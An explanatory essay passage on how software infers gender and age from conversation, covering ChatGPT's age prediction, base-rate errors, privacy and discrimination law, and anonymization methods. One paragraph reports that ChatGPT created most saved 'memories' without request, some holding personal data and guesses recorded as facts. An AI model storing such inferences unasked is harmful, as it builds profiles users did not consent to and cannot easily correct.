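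A test published in October 2026 suggests that the system can miss minors for longer than a week. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes the test, which was run by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, and the chatbot acknowledged this in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

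The model that writes ChatGPT's replies had the information, but the system that classifies accounts didn't act on it. So a chatbot can infer a user's age, or be told it, without the company treating the account differently.

If the system caught 88% of such accounts and each result was independent, it would miss both of two accounts only about once in 70 tries. Either it needs more than a week of use, or something about the test accounts caused the error. The testers were not real 13-year-olds using ChatGPT at a child's usual hours, and the accounts may have been too new to show a pattern. Fowler does not say how many accounts there were, so the test gives no error rate for actual teenagers. OpenAI disputed the institute's wider findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk*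 (2026).

Adults have complained about the opposite error. TechRadar describes paying subscribers who were placed in the teen version, and notes that YouTube's and Instagram's age estimates drew similar complaints. These complaints show that such errors happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many misclassified adults didn't complain.

### Why most flagged users can be adults

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the group it is meant to detect is small. Suppose 5% of users are minors and the classifier is equally accurate for minors and adults. The table shows the results for 10,000 users at two accuracies taken from Liesenfeld and colleagues' age tests: 92% using everything a speaker said, and 67% using the words of a single turn.

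| Among 10,000 users | 92% accuracy | 67% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 460 | 335 |
| Minors missed | 40 | 165 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 760 | 3,135 |
| Share of flagged users who are minors | 38% | 9.7% |

With an accuracy of *a* and a share *b* of minors among the users, the last row is

*ab* / ( *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) )

The adults outnumber the minors by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging 8% of adults produces more flags than correctly flagging 92% of minors. An age check would also be less accurate than these rates suggest, because they come from comparing only the youngest and oldest speakers, while an age check has to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

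Minors may actually make up closer to 10% of ChatGPT's users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports over a billion weekly users in September 2026, and 100 million minors were reported in March. At 10%, about 56% of the people flagged as minors by a classifier with 92% accuracy would be minors. But prediction matters mainly for people who have not said they are under 18. If half of the minors gave their true age, about 50 million would remain among 950 million accounts, bringing the share back to about 5%.

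The system reportedly misses 12% of minors, but the share of flagged people who are minors also depends on how many adults it wrongly flags, and that rate is unpublished. With 100 million minors and 900 million adults, the system would flag 88 million minors. If it also flagged 1% of adults, or 9 million people, 91% of everyone flagged would be minors. If it flagged 10% of adults, or 90 million, just under half would be minors.

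OpenAI's rule of choosing the safer version in doubtful cases means that the classifier misses fewer minors but wrongly flags more adults. Suppose its scores follow bell curves of equal width for minors and adults, and it is initially 92% accurate for both. Moving the cut-off to miss 2% of minors instead of 8% would raise the share of adults wrongly flagged from 8% to about 22%.

### The case for guessing children's ages

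A chatbot that relies on stated birth dates does not protect children who lie about their age. The Youth AI Safety Institute's survey found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used ChatGPT, although OpenAI intends it for people aged 13 and over. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. According to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content*, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI's chatbots might affect children and teenagers.

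Asking everyone for identification would catch more children, but it would also mean collecting documents or selfies from hundreds of millions of adults. With age prediction, only flagged users who want the restrictions lifted are asked. In the example with 92% accuracy, these users make up at most 12% of the total.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. The classifier in that example wrongly flags 1.65 adults for each minor it catches, so flagging is worthwhile if leaving a minor unprotected is more than 1.65 times as bad as restricting an adult. A conversation about suicide with a 13-year-old could easily meet that test. At 67% accuracy the ratio is more than nine to one, which is harder to justify for less important restrictions. The low share of minors among flagged users therefore isn't enough on its own to condemn the system.

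The argument assumes that the teen version protects the teenagers who use it. Fowler reports that it refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, 23% of replies named a hotline after the August launch, down from 33% before it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. If those results hold for real users, correctly identifying a teenager in crisis could sometimes make the response worse.

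OpenAI also had a commercial reason to predict age, because its planned adult mode, with erotic text chats, needed a way to keep children out. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan. The Decoder reports that the company postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026. Mistaking a minor for an adult would matter even more in this mode, because the system would give the child access to sexual content rather than just fail to add a filter.

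In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and promises adults as much freedom as possible. For example, it says the chatbot should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts a suicide. An adult novelist misclassified as a teenager could lose that help, because the teen version's January protections cover depictions of self-harm.

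### The way out of the teen version

An adult who is moved into the teen version receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, then asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may require both. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives neither, but it does receive a date of birth or an age estimate, which is more precise personal information than its original guess.

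Many people object to that exchange. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to delete their account if asked for one. OpenAI defends the policy by saying that adults can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections and never verify their age. But an adult must still choose between losing functions and having their face scanned, only because their data resembled a teenager's.

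In its January announcement, OpenAI promised that wrongly flagged users would always have a fast, simple way to correct the mistake. According to its help page, however, age verification is not always available. Users reclassified by an updated prediction can verify at any time, but in other situations the option varies by account, and a bug in the mobile apps was showing it to people who could not use it. Verifying also benefits privacy, because OpenAI then stops predicting the user's age.

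According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a teenager who gets adult features too early can correct the error by selecting "I'm under 18" and verifying their age. Parents cannot do this for them, so the correction depends on the teenager asking for more restrictions.

### When the guess is right

A correct guess can harm people who deliberately withheld the information. A job applicant may leave her date of birth off her application to avoid age discrimination. If the employer transcribes the interview and software infers that she is over 50, the omission no longer protects her. She may never learn of the inference, which makes discrimination hard to prove.

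A chatbot's answers can shift with the way a user talks, so it could treat people differently without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI openly uses predicted age to decide what a ChatGPT user can do, and it shows no ads in accounts it places in the teen version. The same kind of prediction could just as easily be used to target people with ads or fraud.

A classifier that makes too many mistakes for an age check can still be accurate enough for targeting people. Suppose a fraudster has stolen a company's call transcripts and wants to reach customers over 70, who make up 10% of the total. A classifier with 92% accuracy for both the over-70s and younger customers would produce a list on which only 56% are over 70. But a call to the wrong person costs the fraudster very little, and calling from the list would reach over-70s more than five times as often as calling customers at random.

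Gender and age also help to identify people in transcripts without names. For example, a hospital might publish anonymous interviews with 40 staff members, three of whom are men over 60. A reader who can tell from a transcript that the speaker is a man over 60 has narrowed him down to three people, and a remark about night shifts or a recent operation may reveal which one he is.

### When the guess is wrong

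Wrong guesses about gender are most likely for people whose interests are unusual for their gender. Zaman and Garimella's language model also made far more wrong guesses about women than about men. At the model's error rates, in a group with equal numbers of women and men, 36% of the people it labelled "male" would be women.

The harm from a wrong label depends on what a system does with it. An advertiser's mistake may pass unnoticed, but a chatbot that addresses its user in Arabic has to choose between a masculine and a feminine "you", so a wrong guess would appear repeatedly in its replies.

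A system that labels every speaker as a woman or a man is wrong about anyone who is neither. If 2% of users are neither, its overall accuracy could still be 98%. Test collections usually leave these people out, which makes the reported accuracy look better. The Spoken BNC2014, for example, has no speakers with any other gender label, so nobody could have used it to measure how a classifier treats them.

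Researchers measure accuracy against recorded gender, which can be wrong for transgender people. If a trans woman's record still lists her as male, researchers would count the label "male" as correct and "female" as an error, so a program would score higher by misgendering her.

Liesenfeld and colleagues added a note to their own paper in October 2020, cautioning against labelling people in this way. They asked others working on such models to join the discussion and help build more inclusive resources. They also object on the scientific grounds that people express gender and age differently from one setting to another, and that a conversation is not a classification task for those taking part. The partner effect in telephone calls supports their objection.

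They trained the classifiers anyway, hoping to draw attention to research on real conversations. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to learn how groups differ on average. They are much harder to reconcile in a product that acts on each user's label, because a wrong label affects that user even if errors average out across the group.

### Do people know what their words reveal?

People could protect themselves, or at least consent knowingly, if they could tell what a model would infer. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can, with 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short comments and rated whether a language model could infer each of eight attributes, including age and sex, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers had chosen the comments from a synthetic dataset so that a model could infer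 one target attribute from each.

Participants recognised the target 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five options counted as a "yes". Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). They scored between 42% and 50% on five attributes, including age and sex. Only 8% of participants recognised all four targets, while 14% missed every one. Frequent chatbot users did no better.

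Someone who answered "very likely" to every question would have got 100% on this score. On a second score, which also included credit for ruling out the other seven attributes, participants averaged 0.58. Wang and colleagues compare that with 0.40 for random answers, but someone could have scored 0.50 without reading the comments, by answering "likely" to every question or "unlikely" to every question, so participants did only slightly better than that.

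The scoring may be unfair to participants in places. When the target was occupation, they most often chose age instead, which the researchers found hard to explain. But one of the occupation comments begins "Turning 30 was chill for me", so participants who thought a model could infer the writer's age were right but lost credit.

Once they learned what a model could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, and 28% were not concerned about any. The texts were not their own, which may have kept concern low. But participants had already been told to look for privacy risks, so people chatting normally would probably notice fewer of them. When participants tried to rewrite a comment to hide the attribute, they succeeded 28% of the time. It is therefore unreasonable to treat continued use of a chatbot as informed acceptance of whatever it can infer.

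### Don't people make the same guesses?

People routinely infer gender and age from talk. Liesenfeld and colleagues note that humans can often guess quite specific traits from the style of a single turn, and the readers Singh describes usually recognised a speaker's gender from a transcript. If it is acceptable for a listener to do this, a program that does the same might seem to add no new harm.

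Software differs from human listeners partly in scale. At one minute per user, reading what ChatGPT's billion weekly users write and guessing their ages would take more than 8,000 people a year of full-time work. Software can repeat the job whenever the company likes. A flaw in a shared classifier also affects everyone who talks in the same unusual way, not just the people one prejudiced listener meets.

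OpenAI stores the date of birth or age estimate it gets from Persona, whereas a barman who checks identification keeps no record of it. ChatGPT can also save notes about its users as "memories". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 such entries from conversations donated by 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a note that the user liked Nirvana. The guess was reasonable and harmless, but ChatGPT had recorded it as a fact. Most entries were better grounded, with 84% overlapping directly with the wording of users' conversations.

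Strangers usually don't say how old they think someone is, while ChatGPT users can look up their age category in the settings, are notified if it changes, and can contest it. In that respect OpenAI's system is more open than most human judgements, and far more open than a call centre's hidden score would be. But the settings show only the result, not the topics or habits that led to it, so an adult who has been flagged can't correct the reasoning and has to prove their age instead.

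Humans and software can both draw inferences from the same conversation. *OpenAI Reportedly Pays Contractors $50+ an Hour to Review ChatGPT Chats* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes leaked materials suggesting that contractors read some users' conversations. A person who thinks they are typing only to a machine may therefore also have a human reader, whose impressions of them they cannot correct.

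## How does the law treat a guessed gender or age?

Neither European nor American law generally forbids a company from guessing a customer's gender or age. The rules mostly concern what the company tells the customer and what it does with the guess. Suppose a broadband company runs a classifier over stored transcripts of its customer-service calls to label each caller "female" or "male" and "40 or under" or "over 40", then uses the labels to choose which offers to send.

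### When is a transcript without a name personal data?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. It still covers a transcript after the caller's name is deleted if the company can identify the caller through an account number or the time of the call.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a similar arrangement in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to a consultancy. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. In deciding whether the Board had to tell people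 who would receive their data, the Court took the Board's point of view at the time it collected the comments. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that whether coded data is personal for an outside recipient depends on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data identically to the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

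If the broadband company replaces names with codes and sends the transcripts to an analytics firm for labelling, the transcripts are still personal data for the company because it can reverse the codes. The company must tell callers about the firm. The firm may be able to argue that it holds no personal data, but it can't argue this for callers who give an address or describe an unusual job during the call.

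In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

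### Profiling, accuracy and the right to object

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, behaviour or economic situation. Gender and age aren't among its examples, but the list is open-ended. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, sorting customers by known age or sex purely for statistics isn't necessarily profiling. But the broadband company predicts a trait of each caller and acts on it, so its classifier almost certainly profiles them.

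Callers rang to report a fault or query a bill, and the company probably told them that it recorded calls for training or quality control. Choosing offers based on a guessed gender or age is a new purpose. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, the company needs either fresh consent or a good argument that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends partly on what callers would expect and how the new use could affect them.

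The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and British data protection law has kept this principle. If the classifier matched the 84% accuracy that Garera and Yarowsky reached when dividing callers at 40, the company would hold 16,000 wrong age labels for every 100,000 callers. In its guidance on AI, the British regulator asks organisations to record such inferences as statistically informed guesses, not facts. Storing "over 40, probability 0.71" would therefore be easier to defend than storing "over 40" alone.

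Callers can ask the company to correct a wrong label. In March 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's asylum authority had to correct a refugee's recorded gender identity if it was inaccurate, and that accuracy depends on the authority's purpose in collecting the information. A company that guesses gender to address people correctly would therefore struggle to justify keeping the label "male" for a caller who says she is a woman.

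If a caller objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop, whatever its own interests. If she objects to another use that the company justifies by its "legitimate interests", it may continue only if it shows compelling grounds. Callers can exercise these rights only if they know about the classifier, which makes the duty to inform them especially important.

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions more tightly if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A broadband offer would rarely have such an effect, but refusing someone a phone on credit could. Having another company calculate the score doesn't necessarily avoid the restriction. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cites a ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision, even though a different company made the final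 choice.

### Mr or Ms on a train ticket

The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, complained to the French data protection authority, which found no breach. The case reached the Court of Justice, which ruled that collecting titles is not objectively indispensable, particularly if the aim is to personalise commercial messages (*GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). The company could use general, inclusive greetings instead, according to European Interest's *European Court rules asking train customers to reveal their gender identity violates*. The campaign group ILGA-Europe also stresses the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity in its *Joint statement welcoming CJEU judgment to halt unlawful gender title collection*.

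The Mousse ruling concerns asking for a title, not guessing one. But a company that guesses gender in order to write "Dear Mr Jones" collects the same information less reliably and without the customer's participation, so its case seems no stronger. Under the GDPR, marketing can be a legitimate interest, but the company would still have to show that it needs the gender label for that purpose. The Court added that a customer's right to object doesn't affect whether the processing is necessary, so offering an opt-out wouldn't satisfy this requirement.

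### When can the guess become sensitive?

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, which Bird & Bird's *What is in a name* reproduces.

Ordinary information can still count as special-category data because of what it reveals. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials and others receiving public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, for publication online. Readers could deduce something about a declarant's sexual orientation from the partner's name, so the Court held in 2022 that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data, as Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains.

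A gender label can have the same effect on a call transcript. If a caller mentions "my wife", storing the label "female" beside those words suggests that she is married to a woman. The words alone don't reveal the caller's sexual orientation. The classifier might never produce that label, because it treats "my wife" as evidence of a male speaker, but the company may already have her gender in its customer records.

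A wrong guess can still fall under the special-category rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites a later case against Meta, in which the Court applied those rules to processing that allows sensitive information to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct or the company was looking for it. If the classifier labels a woman "male" and her transcript mentions "my husband", the company's records wrongly suggest that she is a man married to a man, which is sensitive information about sexual orientation.

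On the broadest reading, almost any collection of calls that mention spouses would be sensitive once it included gender. The Court hasn't adopted that reading in a case about transcripts. A company that wants to avoid the question could keep gender labels separate from the transcripts. If the rules apply, it needs both an ordinary legal basis and an exception such as explicit consent, according to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

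### Is a voice recording biometric data?

Under the GDPR, a stored call recording is ordinary personal data. Biometric data must result from specific technical processing that allows or confirms someone's unique identification, and they get special-category protection when an organisation processes them for that purpose. A voiceprint that a company uses to check a caller's identity is therefore special-category data, but estimating gender from pitch without trying to identify anyone generally doesn't fall into that category.

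The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more widely, without requiring that it allow unique identification. The Act also regulates "biometric categorisation", which means assigning people to groups based on their biometric data. Those rules would matter to the broadband company if a transcript counted as biometric data.

The European Commission's guidance suggests that plain text is not biometric data. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission places a system that infers emotions from written text outside the definition, but one that analyses how someone types within it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) extend the first example to stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Both examples concern emotions, but the same definition applies to biometric categorisation. A classifier that uses only a caller's words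 should therefore fall outside the rules, although the guidelines don't bind the courts.

It is less clear whether turn-taking features count as biometric data. The Commission counts voice and keystroke rhythm as behavioural biometrics, and pauses that software measures from a recording to the millisecond are more like keystroke timing than written words. But the Commission's examples don't include a transcript with such timings.

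| Rule | Classifier reads only words | Classifier analyses the voice |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR's general rules | Apply | Apply |
| GDPR's special category for biometric data | Does not apply | Applies if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely |
| AI Act's ban on inferring race, religion and other listed traits | Does not apply | Does not cover gender or age |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for biometric categorisation | Do not apply | Do not cover gender or age, under the draft guidelines |
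| AI Act's duty to tell people about biometric categorisation | Does not apply | Applies |

Hogan Lovells also concludes from the draft guidelines that gender and age aren't special categories under the GDPR, so assigning them to customers from biometrics isn't high-risk on that ground.

The duty to inform took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules (2026) list age and gender classification as examples and include systems that analyse recordings after the event. A feature is exempt if it is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, but a feature used to choose offers is unlikely to qualify. The company would therefore have a specific duty under the AI Act if it analysed the recordings, but not if it analysed the transcripts, even though Wang, Kathol and Bratt found words alone about as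 revealing. The GDPR's duty to inform applies in both cases.

A text classifier can still be high-risk because of how it is used. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or evaluate workers. The transcripts also contain the speech of the company's own call-centre agents, so using the same software to rate their performance could make it high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that legislators have postponed the duties for systems on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

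### American privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the company's duties depend on where its customers live. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's characteristics. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers have a right to see such inferences even when the business generated them internally. A Californian caller could therefore ask the company for the gender and age it guessed for her, though it would not have to reveal how its classifier works.

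California also approved rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs or healthcare. Businesses must notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and often let people opt out. Those already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules exclude advertising, so they would not cover choosing broadband offers.

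Virginia's privacy law, a model for many other states, gives people a right to opt out of profiling for similarly important decisions. Minnesota lets them question the result, learn the reason for it and have it reconsidered if the data were wrong. Colorado's equivalent of the Lithuanian ruling is its rules on "sensitive data inferences" about traits such as sexual orientation. Oregon treats transgender or nonbinary status as sensitive, which could matter if a guessed gender conflicts with the one in the customer's file.

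Lawsuits over AI transcription mostly concern the recording of the conversation, which comes before any guess about the speaker. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies including Verizon allege that Google used its customer-service software to listen to and transcribe their calls without consent. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in February 2025 because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls for its own purposes. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, a man without an Otter account alleges that the company's meeting assistant recorded him and that the company used such conversations to train its software. A later suit in Illinois accuses Fireflies.AI of collecting meeting participants' voiceprints without the written consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires.

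None of the three cases centers on a guessed gender or age. The Illinois law would be a poor basis for such a claim because its definition of biometric identifiers expressly excludes writing samples and demographic data. The Google case could matter more to the broadband company if the company's analytics firm is free to use the calls for its own products.

### When the label leads to different treatment

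Discrimination law limits what the company can do with a guess, regardless of what privacy law allows. EU law bans sex discrimination in access to goods and services, so the company could not charge callers labelled "male" more for the same connection. The EU's general ban on age discrimination covers work but not shopping, although some countries go further. Britain's Equality Act protects adults from unjustified age discrimination by service providers. It also covers treatment based on a characteristic someone is wrongly thought to have, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that its classifier guessed wrong.

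American federal law varies by sector. Employers may not discriminate by sex, or by age against people aged 40 or over, almost the same cutoff that Garera and Yarowsky used. Lenders may not discriminate by sex or, with some exceptions, by age. Federal credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask an applicant's sex, and a form may request a title such as "Ms" or "Mr" only if it makes clear that the answer is optional. A lender that guessed an applicant's sex from a call would defeat the purpose of that rule without asking.

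Deleting the guessed gender may not prevent discrimination, because a program that selects customers directly from words such as "husband" and "dude" can still treat women and men differently. EU law can treat this as indirect discrimination unless the company has a good justification. In the United States, the federal government told its agencies in 2025 to give such claims low priority, though some state laws still apply and private lawsuits remain possible.

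### Laws that push services to estimate age

Child-safety laws, by contrast, push online services to establish users' ages. Since July 2025, the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography and certain other harmful material to use "highly effective" age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, says a user's own statement of age is not enough. Its examples of methods that could work include identity documents, facial age estimation and estimates based on the use of an email address, but not analysis of how someone talks.

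Australia comes closer to endorsing language as evidence of age. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In its guidance, the country's online safety regulator lists language analysis among the signals platforms may use, along with activity that fits a school timetable.

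Estimating age from conversations seems to conflict with data minimisation, the principle that organisations should process no more personal data than they need, because it means analysing every adult user's conversations to find the children. However, it spares most users an identity check, as ChatGPT's age prediction does.

Regulators mainly try to keep age checks proportionate to the risk and restrict how the results are used. Britain's code for online services that children are likely to use lets companies either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or apply the code's protections to everyone, which removes the need to guess ages. If a service does profile users to estimate their age, the code expects it to use the minimum data and not to reuse that data for other purposes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors but doesn't oblige them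 to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2025 that age checks should not give services new ways to identify, profile or track people.

Australia wrote similar limits into its statute. Platforms may not make government identification the only way to prove age, and they must destroy information collected for an age check after using it for the permitted purposes. Other uses generally require voluntary, specific consent. The broadband company's telephone line falls outside these laws. If the company also ran a social network in Australia, it could estimate users' ages but couldn't pass the estimates to the team that chooses broadband offers without the users' consent.

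## What reduces the demographic information in a transcript?

Deleting names removes some strong clues to gender from a transcript but leaves many others. When Boulis and Ostendorf kept the most informative 3% of their two-word sequences, about 9,200, accuracy on Fisher fell only from 92.5% to 90.3% or 90.8%, depending on how they ranked the sequences.

Deleting the most informative words would damage the transcript and still leave some demographic information in it. Accuracy was still about eight percentage points above the baseline after the 5,500 or so most informative single words, over a quarter of the vocabulary, were removed. Those words probably include "so" and "because", and a conversation is hard to follow without such words.

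### Cleaning the transcript

The easiest measure is to delete fillers, laughter and the marks for pauses and overlaps. A simple program can do this in seconds, and most speech recognisers already leave out the fillers.

It is uncertain how much removing fillers and laughter marks from a transcript protects speakers, because the studies added these features to a classifier and did not test removing them. Testing this would require deleting them from the Fisher transcripts and retraining a classifier. Accuracy would probably fall only a little, because many ordinary words also carry information about gender.

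Cleaning a transcript leaves in phrases such as "my wife", which can suggest the speaker's gender, and removes evidence that conversation researchers need. The cleaned version of Jo and Sam's exchange about the tickets omits Jo's "mhm" while Sam was talking and Sam's hesitation before answering, so it is of little use to a researcher studying how listeners show understanding.

### Releasing less text

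A shorter excerpt gives a classifier less evidence about the speaker. Tsaprazlis and colleagues measured this effect on their podcast transcripts by testing whether models could tell if two samples came from the same speaker. Cutting the unknown speaker's sample from about 200 words to 50 raised the equal error rate from 0.285 to 0.350 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.281 to 0.328 for Llama-3.3-70B (chance is 0.5).

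The experiment tested identity, not gender or age. The closest evidence for gender comes from Gillick, whose program barely beat the baseline when given 100 words per speaker.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues also cut the sample of known speech available to the model for comparison from 20 utterances to five. This raised GPT-5-mini's error rate by 0.041, less than the 0.065 increase from shortening the unknown sample. That is encouraging for people who publish transcripts, because they can shorten an excerpt but can't control how much of the speaker's talk is already online.

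Limiting the length of excerpts is still a crude control, because fifty words that include "my husband" can reveal more than 500 that don't. If an archive publishes twenty 50-word excerpts under one speaker code, a reader can join them into a 1,000-word sample. Giving each excerpt a new code would make this harder, but with an error rate of 0.350, a model could still match some of them. Honest readers would also lose the context that explains what a speaker meant.

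### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can reword a transcript while trying to keep its meaning. In the usual method, which Staab and colleagues introduced and *GRASP* (2026) describes, one model reads the text and guesses the writer's traits, then another edits the passages that revealed them. These steps repeat until the guesses fail or for a fixed number of rounds.

In an example from *AgentStealth* (2025), a writer mentions travelling with "my husband", and one model infers that the writer is married. A second model changes the phrase to "a partner", but the first can still infer that the writer is in a relationship, so the second makes the passage vaguer. If the aim were to hide gender, "a partner" might have been enough.

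Rewording alone hides a trait much less often than generalizing or deleting details. Wang and colleagues examined 124 rewrites by their survey participants. Paraphrasing hid the target trait in 37% of the rewrites that used it, compared with 67% for making a detail more general and 63% for deleting it. The researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing strategies. In the full study, ChatGPT hid the trait in 50% of its rewrites after a single simple request, while participants did so in 28% of theirs. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details, found something to change in 78% of the comments. Replacing those details with placeholders hid the trait in 24% of these comments, or about 19% of the total.

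*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of anonymizing Reddit-style posts. A language model guessed each writer's traits from the posts before and after anonymization.

| Version of the text | Gender inferred | Age inferred | Location inferred | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 1.00 |
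| Azure (masks names and other identifiers) | 78.7% | 37.9% | 10.2% | 0.79 |
| DIPPER (general paraphrasing) | 85.6% | 48.2% | 56.1% | 0.94 |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 74.8% | 32.9% | 16.3% | 0.83 |
| RUPTA (rewriting that also aims to keep the text useful) | 78.0% | 37.9% | 4.5% | 0.83 |
| IntentAnony (Shen and colleagues' own method) | 73.2% | 40.0% | 9.8% | 0.96 |

Location was much easier to hide than gender, partly because there are only two gender labels. When a text reveals nothing, a random guess at the writer's gender is still right about half the time, while a guess at their city is almost always wrong. Even so, 73% accuracy is well above half. If the writers included equal numbers of women and men, the best method removed about 40% of the model's advantage over random guessing.

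*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* reports a larger fall in accuracy, from 79% to 53% for gender and from 36% to 24% for age. Its rewriting method finds the words a model attends to most when inferring a trait, and asks the model to explain its reasoning, to guide the edits. But the guesses came from Llama-2-13B-Chat, a 2023 model, and a newer one might have inferred more. The gender percentages also match just 42 and 28 correct answers out of 53, so the 95% confidence interval for the 53% figure is 40% to 66%. The rewritten texts scored between 81% and 87% for overall quality, which covered meaning, readability and the absence of invented details.

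Rewriting a text hides a little demographic information even when it isn't meant to protect privacy. In *Secret Keepers* (2024), language models rephrased texts or corrected their grammar, and classifiers then predicted the writers' traits. The average F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for gender and from 0.35 to 0.26 for age group.

### Rewriting telephone calls

All of these results come from written text. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) rewrote automatic transcripts of Fisher calls. They used 1,944 pairs of conversation sides and rewrote only one side of each pair. Pairs from the same speaker were about different topics, while pairs from different speakers shared a topic, so similar subject matter could not help identify pairs from the same speaker.

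A program that recognises people by their style did little better than chance at matching speakers in rewritten transcripts. GPT-5 and the small open model Gemma-3-4B, which rewrote many utterances together, protected speakers better than GPT-4o-mini, which rewrote one at a time. A model given several utterances can merge short ones or drop a backchannel, while a model given only "yeah" has little to rephrase.

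But this was a test of identity, and the researchers did not try to hide gender. They told the models to replace personal details with invented ones that fitted the speaker's gender, so a caller named Steve might become Mark, and readers would still know that he was a man. The method in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) could have the same problem. It pulls each student's writing towards the average of a group with a similar style. This makes individual students harder to identify, but if most of the group are women, the average may still sound like a woman's writing.

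The rewritten calls also lost some content. GPT-5 cut the average utterance from 9.4 tokens to 5.6. Its versions scored 0.70 and 0.74 on two measures of how closely their meaning matched the originals. Identical transcripts would score 1, while very small models that failed to follow the instructions scored about 0.5. Aggazzotti and colleagues warn that rewriting can lose sarcasm and nuance. Rewriting also makes turn length useless as evidence of how the speakers talked.

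### Adding random noise

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a model's judgement. A program replaces words partly at random, so that readers cannot be sure what the original was. In the version that Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026), in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, set out, any two possible originals *x* and *x*′ and any output *z* must satisfy

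*P*(*z*|*x*) ≤ e^*ε* × *P*(*z*|*x*′)

A smaller *ε* means more noise and a stronger guarantee. With an *ε* of 0.1, an output can be at most about 1.1 times as likely given one original as given another. With an *ε* of 10, the limit is about 22,000 times.

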